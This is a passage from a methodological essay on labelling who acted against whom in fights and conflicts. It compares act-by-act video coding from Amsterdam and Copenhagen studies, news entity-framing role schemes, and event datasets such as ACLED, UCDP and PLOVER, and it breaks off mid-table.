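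Defence may also involve a person who is neither agent nor target. PropBank's *defend* entry has roles for the defender, the defended and the "entity defended against". If someone shields B from A by pushing A back, a record with only an agent and a target has no place for B, so the codebook needs a field for the protected party. It could also require annotators to give the number of the act the defender was responding to. An annotator who can't name such an act should not use the defence label. PreMOn's *Explanation* entry, in FrameNet's frame for defending, describes a similar role for the state of affairs that leads the defender to protect someone.

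### Three acts from the invented fight

Acts 2, 4 and 5 of the invented fight are harder to label than E's shove. One possible set of labels is:

| Act | Direction | Harmed | In the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. B shoves A (0:10) | B to A | A, slightly | disputed |
| 4. C pulls A away (0:20) | C to A | nobody directly | nobody, if C wanted to stop the fight |
| 5. B punches A while C holds A (0:25) | B to A | A | B |

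The direction of the shove is clear, but the other two layers, harm and blame, are not. If the codebook requires a visible injury, annotators would record no harm, because the table of acts doesn't mention one. Some annotators will blame A for the insult and others will blame B for being the first to use force, so the codebook should let them answer "disputed" or name both. The shove fits the visible part of retaliation because A had just insulted B, but it doesn't fit defence unless the codebook treats an insult as an attack.

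C's pull at 0:20 is an intervention, and C seems to want to end the fight. The pull did not directly harm A, though A might see it differently after the punch at 0:25.

That punch came 11 seconds after A punched B, so it too has the visible part of retaliation. It does not count as defence, because C is holding A and A is no longer attacking anyone. If A were still kicking at B from C's grip, it could count as defence. On the facts in the table, B wrongly harmed A, so A is a victim of this act even though A threw the previous punch.

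Few people would blame C for B's punch, but none of the three layers shows that C was holding A when the punch landed, so the record also needs start and end times.

Different people can fill in different layers. If one annotator records direction and harm and another judges blame, the second annotator's sympathies can't affect who is recorded as the agent. This takes more staff time. A project that doesn't need a verdict can leave the blame column empty.

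## Coding fights recorded on video

Video suits act-by-act labelling because researchers can replay a fight until they have worked out who did what to whom. Other sources have larger gaps. *Capturing Violence in the Night-Time Economy* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) reports that only a quarter to a third of the violent incidents in hospital emergency records also appear in police records, and that people who describe their own fights may misremember or dramatise them. The Amsterdam study of third parties by Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues shows how the coding works.

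### From 165 recordings to 46 conflicts

Between April and August 2017, camera operators in Amsterdam watched live footage of the city's crime hot spots around the clock and saved the conflicts they noticed. They normally noted only violence and other offences, but the researchers asked for non-violent conflicts too, because a sample of only violent ones would leave out fights that third parties had prevented. The operators looked for signs such as people pushing each other, taking off their jackets, or walking away and coming back. The study is part of Ejbye-Ernst's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Intervention in (inter)action*.

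The operators supplied 165 recordings, of which only 62 showed a conflict clearly and completely enough to code. The researchers wanted to know whether people change how they intervene, so they dropped 16 conflicts in which no third party intervened more than once, leaving 46.

### Coding each act

The codebook defines 12 behaviours, which the researchers grouped into three levels of aggression:

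| Level | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Low | Calming hand gestures, non-forceful touching |
| Medium | Blocking or holding back, hauling someone off, pushing, aggressive gestures, invading someone's space |
| High | Hitting, kicking, striking with an object, throwing or aggressively pulling, wrestling |

These are everyday categories. Ejbye-Ernst considered breaking them down into smaller movements, such as bending an elbow or closing a hand, but decided this would take more work and lose information, since a closed hand can be part of a punch or a friendly fist bump.

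Each person in a recording has a unique identifier. The coder watches the footage in BORIS, a free program for logging behaviour, and enters who acted, what they did and toward whom. BORIS adds the time. The coder also marks the act as conflict behaviour or an intervention. The records were detailed enough for Lakdawala and colleagues to reuse one fight in their statistical model.

An act counts as an intervention if the agent directs it at someone who is in a conflict with somebody else, even if the agent was one of the main antagonists a moment earlier.

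Ejbye-Ernst gives a good reason for not assigning anyone a fixed role. Some earlier researchers defined the perpetrator as the person whom the police charged with assault, but people who step in respond to what they see at the time, when nobody knows who will be charged. Coders can also make the mistake of labelling people by the outcome, because they can watch the end of the fight before they label the beginning.

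One fight in the thesis shows role changes that a single fixed label per person would not record. A man whom Ejbye-Ernst calls Mike arrives at a grocery store just after closing time, and a security guard, "Jonas", turns him away. After a long standoff, Mike punches Jonas in the face, and the two fall over wrestling. Other people separate them, but Jonas breaks free and kicks Mike, who is still on the ground. Mike is the agent of the punch and the target of the kick. Another man, "Ruben", at first stands between Mike and Jonas with his palms raised. Seconds later, as they close in on each other again, he pulls and shoves Jonas backwards.

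Applied to the invented fight between A, B and C, the codebook would give roughly these labels:

| Act | Behaviour | Level | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A insults B | None, unless A also gestures | None | None |
| 2. B shoves A | Push | Medium | Conflict |
| 3. A punches B | Hitting | High | Conflict |
| 4. C pulls A away | Hauling off | Medium | Intervention |
| 5. B punches A | Hitting | High | Conflict |
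| 6. B kicks A | Kicking | High | Conflict |
| 7. C punches B | Hitting | High | Unclear |

The last act, C's punch, is hard to code. If B is still fighting A, the punch fits the definition of an intervention, even though C is not making peace. If B and C are now fighting each other, the punch is conflict behaviour. In a later chapter of the thesis, Ejbye-Ernst counts only non-violent acts as interventions, and under that rule the punch makes C an antagonist. Either rule can work, but a codebook needs to state which one applies.

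### How often third parties changed their behaviour

Third parties matter because they often get involved. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research on digital behaviour, cites camera footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa in which bystanders intervened in just over 90 percent of incidents of public aggression. But *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* points out that such a figure doesn't show how bystanders intervene.

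Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues analysed 565 interventions by 125 third parties. In each case, the person's previous act had also been an intervention, so the researchers could compare the two. The table shows how often the later intervention was gentler, equally aggressive or rougher.

| Level of the previous intervention | Cases | Next one gentler | Next one at the same level | Next one rougher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
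| Low | 133 | not possible | 64 | 69 |
| Medium | 411 | 77 | 321 | 13 |
| High | 21 | 13 | 8 | not possible |

About 70 percent of the interventions (393) were at the same level of aggression as the person's previous one. Of the rest, only four went straight from low to high or from high to low.

The 70 percent figure overstates how consistent people were, because most interventions were at the medium level. About 58 percent would match even if a person's previous level made no difference to the next one. People who had just intervened gently were not very consistent, since their next intervention was rougher in 69 of 133 cases.

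The researchers used a regression model to separate this consistency from the influence of the person the third party was trying to stop, and found that both mattered. Compared with someone whose previous intervention was at the medium level, a person who had just intervened at the low level had 2.4 times the odds of doing so again rather than moving to the medium level. The corresponding figure for the high level was 7.5.

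Third parties intervened more aggressively when the target had already committed more violent acts. Each earlier act multiplied the odds of a low-level intervention, relative to a medium-level one, by 0.79, so three acts halved them. Each act also multiplied the odds of a high-level intervention by 1.26. Third parties were much less likely to use high-level aggression against people they seemed to know. Only 22 of the 565 interventions were high-level, so the estimates for that level are uncertain.

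Coding errors may explain some of the changes. If a person grips someone firmly twice and a coder records one grip as a light touch, the person will appear to have changed. Ejbye-Ernst coded all the footage, and a trained graduate student independently coded about a fifth of it. They counted as agreeing only if they recorded the same behaviour by the same person toward the same target within one second. Cohen's kappa was 0.54 for low aggression, 0.62 for medium and 0.67 for high, which is usually called moderate to substantial agreement.

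The results suggest that the roles are fairly stable but not fixed. Someone who intervenes calmly will often do so again, but may become rougher if the other person is violent. The figures don't show how often people switch between fighting and intervening, because the sample of 565 includes only interventions that directly followed another intervention by the same person. It excludes acts such as Mike's punch and Jonas's kick.

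### Escalating and conciliatory acts

A simpler scheme codes each act as escalating or conciliatory, based on its apparent effect on the conflict. In *Third Parties, Violence, and Conflict Resolution*, Levine, Taylor and Best (2011) used it to code the behaviour of antagonists and third parties in CCTV footage of 42 incidents involving 312 people. They then compared incidents that ended in violence with those that did not. Third parties were more likely to conciliate than to escalate, and this tendency grew with the size of the group. Conciliatory acts also worked better when several people performed them than when one person did.

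An early draft of the study, *Intra-group Regulation of Violence* by Levine, Best and Taylor, describes coding that labels both whole cases and individual acts. The coders first identified one "instigator", one "target" and the active bystanders in each clip, then recorded each act and its recipient. A target who hits back keeps that label, as does a bystander who joins the attack, but the record of acts shows what each did. An analyst can find role reversals in that record by treating the role labels only as names.

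The draft's coders agreed on 82 percent of the instigators' acts and 85 percent of the bystanders' acts. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they can't be compared directly with the Amsterdam kappas.

The draft codes C's attempt to pull A away as de-escalating, a category that includes holding people back and pulling them away. The Amsterdam study codes the same act as medium aggression. The draft's label is based on the act's apparent effect on the conflict, while the Amsterdam label is based on the force C uses.

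In *Does Third-Party Intervention Matter?* (2023), Ejbye-Ernst found that physically forceful intervention stopped conflict behaviour, while expressions of disapproval had no noticeable effect. The version in the thesis covers 52 of the Amsterdam conflicts, divided into three-second slices. An antagonist's odds of continuing the conflict were about half as high if somebody had intervened against them in the previous slice. The forceful interventions analysed were pushing, blocking, holding back and hauling off, which all count as medium aggression on the three-level scale. A higher score on that scale therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the third party made things worse.

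Ejbye-Ernst recorded the time of each act before dividing the fights into slices, so the analysis could be repeated with slices of one to five seconds. The findings broadly held across these lengths.

### Bouncers as parties and as interveners

Bouncers are a useful test of whole-case labels because the same job can put them in different roles in a conflict. They may break up a fight between customers or end up in one themselves. Liebst, Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues (2019), in *Intervention or Involvement*, searched 933 closed police cases of violence in central Copenhagen. They found 164 with video, and 28 of those showed bouncers and customers clearly enough to code.

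In 11 cases, at least one bouncer was directly in conflict with a customer, and bouncers used physical aggression in 8 of them. In the other 17, the bouncers only intervened between customers, and none used physical aggression. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

But the researchers still gave each case a single label. If a bouncer first intervened and later became a party to the conflict, they counted the case as direct involvement. The 17 peaceful cases are therefore those in which the bouncers remained interveners throughout. The published counts don't show how many of the 11 others began as attempts to break up a fight. If several did, intervening would be riskier than zero out of 17 suggests. This matters because Liebst and colleagues recommend that bars use bouncers mainly as third-party mediators. Recording the bouncer's role at each act would have shown how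 often mediation turned into a fight.

For the violent cases, the researchers determined the bouncer's role immediately before the aggression. This is a good rule for any codebook. Otherwise, throwing a punch could get an intervener coded as a party to the conflict, and that role would then seem to explain the punch.

The sample probably overstates how often bouncers in a conflict become violent, since a peaceful argument at the door seldom reaches the police. Coding aggression also requires judgement, because the definition includes excessive force but not proportionate force. In one borderline case, a bouncer put an uncooperative customer in a forceful headlock, which the researchers decided was proportionate. They report that the overall results held however they coded the few unclear cases.

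### Video annotation in 2026

Researchers who need to see a whole conflict still have to discard most of their footage. For *Affiliation as a Social Tension Buffer in the Aftermath of Street Fights*, Pighini, Norscia and colleagues (2026) started with 2,888 recorded incidents from Amsterdam and were left with 30 clips showing 131 bystanders. They required clear footage of the conflict from beginning to end, and bystanders who stayed in view before and after it began.

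Pighini and colleagues coded signs of anxiety, such as pacing and touching one's face, and friendly contact with other people. They found that both increased when bystanders witnessed a fight. A second coder checked 10 percent of the videos, and agreement between coders (kappa) was 0.89.

A fixed bystander label is reasonable here because the researchers excluded anyone who fought or intervened. The study can't show when a bystander becomes a participant, but that wasn't its purpose. Its codebook lists blocking people and holding them back as physically aggressive behaviours, so even researchers who share footage and parts of a codebook can classify the same act differently.

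Coding by hand limits how much footage researchers can use. Ejbye-Ernst described the work needed for a much larger sample as almost insurmountable, and advised researchers to use the simplest coding that answers their question. Automated annotation could reduce that work, but it can still give each person one fixed role, even when it records times precisely.

*MAVEN* (2026) presents an annotation pipeline that uses AI agents and includes a sample description of an attack in a pedestrian tunnel. Each person keeps the same label throughout the description. "Aggressor 1" hits the "Victim" from behind at 0:03. Between 0:14 and 0:20, the Victim knocks Aggressor 1 unconscious. "Aggressor 2" then tries to intervene, and the Victim throws him to the ground and strikes him.

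The man may well deserve to be called a victim, since the others appear to have started the fight. But anyone who counted only the labels would miss that he struck the most damaging blow. Aggressor 2's label is even odder, because his only act in the timeline is an attempt to intervene, which makes him a third party in that act under the Amsterdam definition. The timeline is detailed enough for a reader to recover the agents and targets.

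*A³Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about aggression in videos, comes closer to labelling by act. In its worked examples, a model first lists the people and identifies those involved in the physical interaction. It then identifies who is initiating and who is receiving before assigning the roles of aggressor, victim and bystander.

This order is sensible, but the examples assign roles by the direction of the act, calling the initiator the aggressor and the receiver the victim. In the invented fight, this rule would make B the aggressor in the shove and the victim in the punch four seconds later. It would also make C an aggressor for pulling A away, unless the scheme had a separate category for interventions.

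### What silent footage misses

The Amsterdam cameras recorded no sound. Without sound, a coder would miss A's insult in the invented fight, and the fight would seem to start with B's shove, just as it does when the record starts late. In the grocery store footage, Mike shouts something at Jonas, but without sound a coder can't tell whether it was an insult, a threat or a complaint about the opening hours.

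Missing the opening of a fight can be serious, because *Intergroup violence* (2025), an analysis of filmed street fights between groups, describes opponents agitating each other with threats and provocations before any violence breaks out. Without sound, coders can see a raised fist but will miss a spoken threat made without a gesture. The lack of sound was one reason Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues reduced an existing eight-level scale of aggression to three levels.

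A friend shouting "leave it" may look much like one shouting "hit him". Ejbye-Ernst could code only visible disapproval, such as gestures and light touches. This weakens the finding that third parties' expressions of disapproval had no noticeable effect, since spoken disapproval may work better.

Footage also seldom shows the history between the parties. A shove may be about a debt they have argued over for years. The researchers inferred who knew whom from clues such as arriving together, wearing matching clothes or holding hands. Those clues can identify friends in a group, but are less useful for spotting enemies who arrive separately.

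Some conflicts never enter the sample. Street cameras don't cover homes, and operators can't spot a quarrel between two people who stand still and keep their hands down. Operators may also be quicker to suspect some ethnic groups than others. Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues gave them a list of behaviours to look for partly to reduce this bias, but could not rule it out.

Recordings with sound fill some of these gaps. Weenink and colleagues used phone videos and could analyse what opponents said as well as what they did. For motives and past events, Liebst and colleagues suggest combining video with interviews or police files. Those sources are again subject to problems of memory and self-justification, so coders should record what a witness reports separately from what they can see themselves.

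## Labelling how news articles portray the parties

Annotators who work from news articles have only what the writer chose to include, in the writer's words. Many projects therefore label the roles that the article portrays, which may not match what the parties did.

Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News*, call this task entity framing. An entity is a named party, such as a person, an organisation or a country. They collected 1,378 articles about climate change and the war between Russia and Ukraine, and labelled 5,856 places where an entity's name appears. Each label applies to one of these places, so the same party can be labelled an antagonist in one paragraph and innocent in another.

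### From heroes and villains to 22 roles

Earlier schemes were coarser. *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3* (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to name the hero, villain and victim of each article, and compared its answers with human labels. In a report on towns that had voted against fracking, the human label for the villain was the oil and gas industry. In a report on anti-fracking canvassers in one of those towns, the industry was labelled the victim and environmental organisations the villain. Labels like these can show that a party's role differs between articles, but not where it changes within one.

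Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) note in *SemEval 2025 Task 10* that a 2022 competition used the same three roles for memes. Other researchers had tried letting software discover the character types by itself. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a 2016 project that produced 50 types, including "Job" and "Year". They consider only "refugee" and "immigrant" informative.

Mahmoud and colleagues kept three main roles, but divided them into 22 finer ones:

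| Main role | How the text presents the party | Finer roles |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | As a positive driving force | Guardian, martyr, peacemaker, rebel, underdog, virtuous |
| Antagonist | As causing conflict or opposing the protagonist | Instigator, conspirator, tyrant, foreign adversary, traitor, spy, saboteur, corrupt, incompetent, terrorist, deceiver, bigot |
| Innocent | As blameless, and often as suffering | Forgotten, exploited, victim, scapegoat |

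Four of the finer roles matter most in conflicts. An instigator starts a conflict or provokes violence or unrest. A guardian protects people or values. A victim suffers physical or economic harm from circumstances beyond its control, such as an assault, a war or sanctions. A scapegoat is unjustly blamed for something, often to divert attention from the real culprit.

The definition of "victim" was originally broader. The teams noticed early on that the exploited, the forgotten and scapegoats are all victims of some kind, so they restricted the label to physical and economic harm, according to the project's full guidelines (Stefanovitch, Mahmoud and colleagues, *Multilingual Characterization and Extraction of Narratives from Online News*). Even so, 83.6 percent of the "innocent" labels in the corpus are "victim".

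These roles combine judgments that a codebook for acts would keep separate. "Innocent" requires both suffering and blamelessness, so there is no label for someone who gets hurt after starting a fight. No antagonist role fits a person who simply hits somebody. The list is better suited to political news, where people accuse each other of tyranny and deceit, than to a report of a bar brawl.

### What a label attaches to

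Mahmoud and colleagues define the task as a function:

f(S, [i, j]) = {r₁, …, rₖ} ⊆ R

S is the full text of the article, and i and j are the positions where a mention starts and ends. R is the set of roles in the table. The result is a set of one or more roles for that mention. Here a mention refers to a party, whereas in the earlier discussion of units it referred to an act.

The input includes the position of each mention, so two mentions of "Russia" in the same article can have different roles. A whole-case label would depend only on the party and the case.

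The result is a set of roles because a text can present a party in several ways at once. A country that brokers a ceasefire, for example, may be both a peacemaker and a guardian. Multiple roles are fairly unusual, as mentions have 1.12 finer roles on average. They don't count as a change of role, since the party has all of them at the same point in the text.

### How the annotators worked

Each language had its own team of three to five annotators, most with a background in linguistics, social science or earlier annotation work. Two annotators labelled each article, and a curator, often the head of the language team, compared their labels and settled the differences. Once the quality improved, the curators checked less often but continued random checks.

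Annotators labelled only entities that were central to the story. The guidelines describe this choice as subjective and ask annotators to base it on a careful reading of the article and "the story it is pushing". In one article about a speech by Vladimir Putin at an aircraft factory, annotators did not label the factory or the television channel that reported the visit.

They also left out parties without a proper name. "Russian forces" and "residents of Ukraine" count as named because they contain a place name, but "migrants" does not. This could be a serious gap when labelling conflict reporting, where the people who get hurt are often called only "civilians" or "a passer-by".

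Agreement differed between languages. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does.

| Language | Articles | Labelled mentions | Mentions per article | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 274 | 656 | 2.4 | 0.73 |
| English | 229 | 775 | 3.4 | 0.46 |
| Hindi | 377 | 2,609 | 6.9 | 0.46 |
| Portuguese | 337 | 1,365 | 4.1 | 0.47 |
| Russian | 161 | 451 | 2.8 | 0.44 |
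| All | 1,378 | 5,856 | 4.2 | 0.56 |

Mahmoud and colleagues call this moderate agreement. Piskorski and colleagues cite 0.667 as the recommended minimum for alpha, and only Bulgarian exceeds it. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the Bulgarian result to the small number of entities, but Russian has even fewer labelled mentions and the lowest agreement. Their explanation is more plausible if agreement depends on the number of entities per article.

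Two annotators can agree that Russia is the antagonist and still choose different finer roles, such as "tyrant" and "foreign adversary". They can also disagree about which names are central enough to label. An alpha of 0.46 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that annotators confused heroes with villains. The curators' corrections should also have made the final labels more consistent than the alphas indicate.

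Labelling on this scale takes a lot of work. The wider campaign involved more than 35 people and took over eight months to cover 2,419 articles, although annotators also had to identify the claims in each article and write explanations. A 2025 competition for software that assigns the roles then used an enlarged corpus of 1,779 articles with 7,396 labelled mentions.

### Following one party through an article

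Under the guidelines, when a party's role changes within an article, annotators label only the mentions where a new role begins. Suppose an article mentions NATO 20 times. The first ten mentions present it as a virtuous guardian, the next five as a foreign adversary and the last five as exploited. The annotator labels only mentions 1, 11 and 16, and an analyst can assume that each role continues until the next label.

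The rule is less clear if mention 21 presents NATO as a virtuous guardian again. One part of the rule is to label the first mention after every change, which would include mention 21. Another part is to label the first mention with each distinct set of roles, and NATO already has a label for that set. An annotator who follows the second part will not record the return to the earlier role. This matters in an escalating conflict because a party may switch back and forth between roles several times.

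Annotators could mark a mention as both antagonist and innocent, as they might for "the provoked attacker", but the curators excluded such mentions from the published corpus, so no single mention in it is labelled as a mixed portrayal. These are also among the hardest cases to label as a whole.

The newspaper report of the invented fight shows another problem because it tells the acts out of order. If A and B were names, A would probably be labelled a victim in the first sentence and an instigator in the last, where a witness says that A started it. B would be labelled an antagonist, with "instigator" as the closest finer role. Only A's label changes, from innocent to antagonist, although A's insult came first in the fight.

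A may not get the second label. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' version of the guidelines, annotators should not label names in quotations or other reported speech, and the claim about the insult comes from a witness. Annotators would then label A only as a victim. Stefanovitch and colleagues' version doesn't include this rule, and several of its examples are quotations.

### How often do portrayed roles change?

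Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Piskorski and colleagues report how many entities change roles within an article. The closest figure is that 74 percent of the distinct names in the corpus (1,513) have only one label, which is too few to show a change.

But the figure doesn't show whether changes within an article are common or rare. These 1,513 names account for only about a quarter of the labelled mentions, because some names with several labels appear dozens of times. The count also treats "Putin" and "Vladimir Putin" as different names, so a party could have a different role under each name and still look as if it never changed. On the other hand, a name with five labels may have received them in five different articles.

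Anyone with the corpus could count the articles in which a party's main role changes. According to the website of SemEval, the competition's organiser, the label files list the article, position and roles of each mention. An analyst could merge the different names for each party and sort its labels by position to find the changes. The count would be a minimum because the rule about returning to an earlier role is unclear.

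The choice of articles may also make role changes look rarer than they are in ordinary reporting. SemEval's articles come mainly from alternative news sites, many of which fact-checkers had identified as potential sources of disinformation. The researchers also used software to rank articles by how persuasive their language was. A writer who wants to persuade readers that one side is evil has little reason to portray it as innocent later in the same article.

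*FRaN-X* (Muratov, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) finds the entities in an article, predicts their roles and displays each entity's roles on a timeline, which makes changes easier to see. To train the tool, the researchers copied each label to other mentions of the same entity, since annotators had to mark only the first mention. If an entity's role changes, the copying needs to stop at the next label, or it will erase the change. The timeline follows the article's order, which won't match the order of events if the story is told out of order.

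### An article about a speech by Putin

Mahmoud and colleagues' example of a labelled article is about Putin's visit to the aircraft factory. Putin tells the workers that Russia is fighting for its survival, then recounts the events he says led to the war. The sentence about survival is the guidelines' example of a guardian. The other roles in the table are plausible readings of the definitions.

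| Order in the article | Time of the events | What Putin claims | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | Russia is fighting for its survival | Russia: guardian |
| 2 | After the Soviet collapse | Others put pressure on Russia and sent terrorists | Russia: victim |
| 3 | Later, including 2014 | The West rehabilitated Nazism and contributed to a coup in Ukraine | The West: instigator |
| 4 | 2022 | Russia had to launch its "special operation" to protect people | Russia: guardian |
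| 5 | Since 2022 | Western countries hoped to break Russia quickly | Western countries: foreign adversary |

Russia's role changes twice in the order the article presents events, from guardian to victim and back to guardian, but only once in chronological order, from victim to guardian. Labelling Russia a "protagonist" for the whole article would lose Putin's claim that Russia was a victim before it became a protector, which is an important part of his justification for the war.

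The table also omits the most important act, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A record of acts would list Russia as the agent and Ukraine as the target, but the portrayed roles don't show this. The annotators made no mistake, because their task was to label the article's version of the war.

### Portrayal and deed

Under the guidelines, annotators may use only the information in the article, not outside knowledge or even common sense. To label a scapegoat, for instance, they decide whether the text presents the blame as unjust, without investigating whether it was.

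The same act can therefore lead to opposite roles. The guidelines mention climate activists who chain themselves to trees. A sympathetic article portrays them as rebels (protagonists), while a hostile one portrays them as instigators and saboteurs (antagonists).

The difference is more troubling when the article repeats a false account. Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in 2022. The guidelines include a fully labelled example of a Portuguese news report in which the Russian ambassador to the United Nations blames Ukraine for the killings. They label the ambassador a guardian and "Kiev" a tyrant, a bigot and a deceiver. Anyone who used these labels as evidence of who did what in Bucha would blame the wrong side.

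The Portuguese newspaper called the event a massacre and pointed out that the ambassador had not shown the video he cited as proof. The labels still largely follow the ambassador's story, and no field records whose story it is. "Portrayed role" can therefore mean the view of the writer or of someone the writer quotes, and an analyst studying media bias needs to know which.

A third example, a Russian report about refugees from near the town of Chasov Yar, suggests a remedy. The published labels make the refugees victims, the Ukrainian armed forces terrorists and the Russian military guardians. The same article can also be broken down into the acts it reports:

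| Reported act | Agent | Target | Whose claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones hunt civilians | Ukrainian forces | Civilians | An evacuated woman |
| Soldiers evacuate seven civilians | Russian forces | Civilians | The news report |
| Fighting costs the enemy up to 450 personnel in a day | Russian forces (implied) | Ukrainian forces | Russia's defence ministry |

Ukrainian forces are the agent in the first act and the target in the third, but the article portrays them only as terrorists. The act labels show who reportedly harmed whom, while the portrayal labels show whose suffering the article presents as undeserved. Both are needed to show that the article reports heavy Ukrainian losses without presenting the Ukrainians as victims.

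Recording who makes each claim also matters here, because all three claims reached readers through Russian sources. The table of acts still records only what the article reports, so a researcher would need other evidence to find out what happened near Chasov Yar.

### Role schemes from 2026

Work from 2026 has produced new sets of roles, some of which would help with labelling fights. *IRON-Meme* (2026), a benchmark for understanding memes, has separate dimensions for morality (heroes, villains and victims) and power (winners and losers). A loser is defeated or powerless, while a victim deserves sympathy. With these labels, an annotator could record that a text presents A as beaten without also recording that it presents A as innocent.

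Other researchers have dropped the fixed list. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which language models generate their own label for each party in a news story, such as "Scapegoated Visionary". Free labels can express mixed portrayals that Mahmoud and colleagues' curators had to exclude. But they are harder to count, since two models may generate different labels for the same portrayal.

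*ExTax* (2026), a system for detecting disinformation, instead uses six broad groups of roles, including "Overt Aggressors" and "Marginalized Sufferers". It prompts a language model to label whether each group appears in a text and give a short explanation. That may be enough to spot manipulative writing, but a text in which two sides take turns as aggressor would get the same "yes" for "Overt Aggressors" as a text with one aggressor throughout.

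*A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (2026) comes closest to labelling by act. It uses a language model to label each group in an "event chain" as a hero, a victim, a threat or neutral. An event chain is a sentence from the analysis that describes how one thing causes another. A group can be a threat in one chain and a victim in the next, even if both chains come from the same article. In the invented fight, "A's insult led B to shove A" and "B's kick injured A" would be separate chains, and A could have a different role in each. The roles are still portrayals, so a conflict researcher would need to add the agent, the target and the time of each event.

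## Recording who acted against whom in armed conflicts

Political scientists also use news reports, but they record what armed groups did rather than how an article portrays those groups. They compile the reports into event datasets, tables with one row per event. Three families of these datasets differ in whether a row shows who attacked whom.

### ACLED: two actors in no particular order

ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, covers political violence and protests in every country. Its researchers enter the two main parties to each event as Actor 1 and Actor 2. In a battle, either could be the attacker. The order matters only in violence against civilians, where the civilians are always Actor 2.

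ACLED divides events by day, so five days of fighting in one area become five events. If the same two parties fight twice in the same place on the same day, ACLED normally merges the fights into one event, so a morning raid and an evening reprisal can end up in a single row. ACLED (2022) also leaves out the time of day.

Vague dates can reverse the order of events. If a report says only that a raid happened "last week", ACLED dates it to the middle of that week and marks the date as imprecise. A raid that took place on Monday would then seem to follow a reprisal on Tuesday.

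### UCDP: battles and one-sided violence

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records only lethal violence. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor uses armed force against another organised actor or civilians, causing at least one direct death. UCDP separates fighting between two organised parties from one-sided violence, in which a government or formally organised group kills civilians.

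Each row has a side A and a side B. In one-sided violence, side A is always the perpetrator. In a conflict between a government and rebels, side A is always the government, whoever attacked. The side A column therefore shows who acted against whom in only some of the rows.

UCDP records how many people died on each side, while ACLED gives only a total for the event. UCDP's labels can therefore show who was harmed in a battle without showing who attacked.

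UCDP also publishes a yearly dataset of one-sided violence, which includes an actor only if it killed at least 25 civilians in that calendar year (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook*). UCDP codes anything below that as an absence of one-sided violence. If two rebel groups kill 26 and 24 of each other's civilian supporters, only the first appears as a perpetrator that year. UCDP's event dataset includes killings below the threshold only if the group reaches it in another year since 1989.

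Doubt about the perpetrator can also keep a group out of the yearly data. When UCDP is unsure which parties were involved in an incident, it adds the deaths to its high estimate, but it uses its best estimate to decide whether a group meets the threshold.

### CAMEO and PLOVER: source, action, target

CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations) and PLOVER (Political Language Ontology for Verifiable Event Records) record an action, its agent (called the source) and its target. The Open Event Data Alliance intended PLOVER to replace CAMEO. PLOVER reduces CAMEO's roughly 250 numbered codes to 18 broad categories, such as AID, THREATEN and ASSAULT, or 15 in a later version.

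Software usually does this coding, and the unit it codes is smaller than an ACLED or UCDP event. Högbladh explains that a CAMEO event is a single action, such as a taunt, an attack or a retreat, whereas a UCDP event can contain several. A row in ACLED or UCDP is therefore more like a very short case than an act.

An act's category in PLOVER depends on whether somebody announced it, carried it out or ended it. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on these rules, illustrates this with Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist who staged a 24-hour hunger strike in prison to protest against abuses by Algerian security forces. For comparison, the researchers invented cases in which he announces the strike or ends it.

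| What Sidhoum does | PLOVER category | Broader type |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a hunger strike | THREATEN | Verbal conflict |
| Stages the hunger strike | PROTEST | Material conflict |
| Ends it after negotiations | YIELD | Material cooperation |

Sidhoum is the source and the security forces are the target in all three rows. Distinguishing announcing from acting helps in studying escalation, because a militia's threat of revenge and the revenge itself get different labels.

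But "conflict" in PLOVER does not imply blame. This table has two conflict acts by Sidhoum and none by the security forces, because the abuses that led to the protest have no separate rows. The other two schemes would omit the hunger strike, because ACLED doesn't count individual hunger strikes as protests and UCDP requires armed force and a death.

### A raid, a reprisal and a counter-reprisal

Suppose two militias, Hill and River, fight three times in the same town:

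| Act | Time | Agent | Target | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | Monday | Hill | River | 3 River fighters |
| Reprisal | Wednesday morning | River | Hill | 2 Hill fighters |
| Counter-reprisal | Wednesday evening | Hill | River | None |

The direction reverses twice. If the two militias kill enough people that year for UCDP to include them, the schemes would record the chain roughly as follows:

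| Scheme | Events | What the scheme loses | Reversals an analyst can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 2 | Direction, and the division between Wednesday's two acts | 0 |
| UCDP | 2 | Direction, and the counter-reprisal, which killed nobody | 0 |
| PLOVER | 3 | Possibly the order of Wednesday's acts | 2, if the order is known |

If the acts were spread over three days, ACLED would record a third event, but still not who acted against whom. An analyst could try to infer this from UCDP's death counts by assuming that the side with more dead was the target. That works for the raid and the reprisal here, but it would fail whenever the attackers lost more people than the side they attacked.

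PLOVER preserves the most information, but if its records contain only dates, they don't show the order of acts within a day. An analyst who put Wednesday's acts in the wrong order would find one reversal instead of two. *CAMEO* (2003) has reciprocal codes for acts that both parties perform. If a report says two groups "clashed" and an analyst splits the clash into two successive attacks, the data will contain a reversal that nobody reported.

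### A town in Sudan that changed hands

A real example comes from the Open Event Data Alliance, which quotes an Agence France-Presse report from April 1997. Sudanese government forces had recaptured a town in South Kordofan from the rebel Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA). The word "recaptured" implies an earlier act, in which the rebels took the town. If they did so by force, and people died both times, the schemes would record these two acts:

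| Scheme | Rebels take the town | Government retakes it |
|---|---|---|
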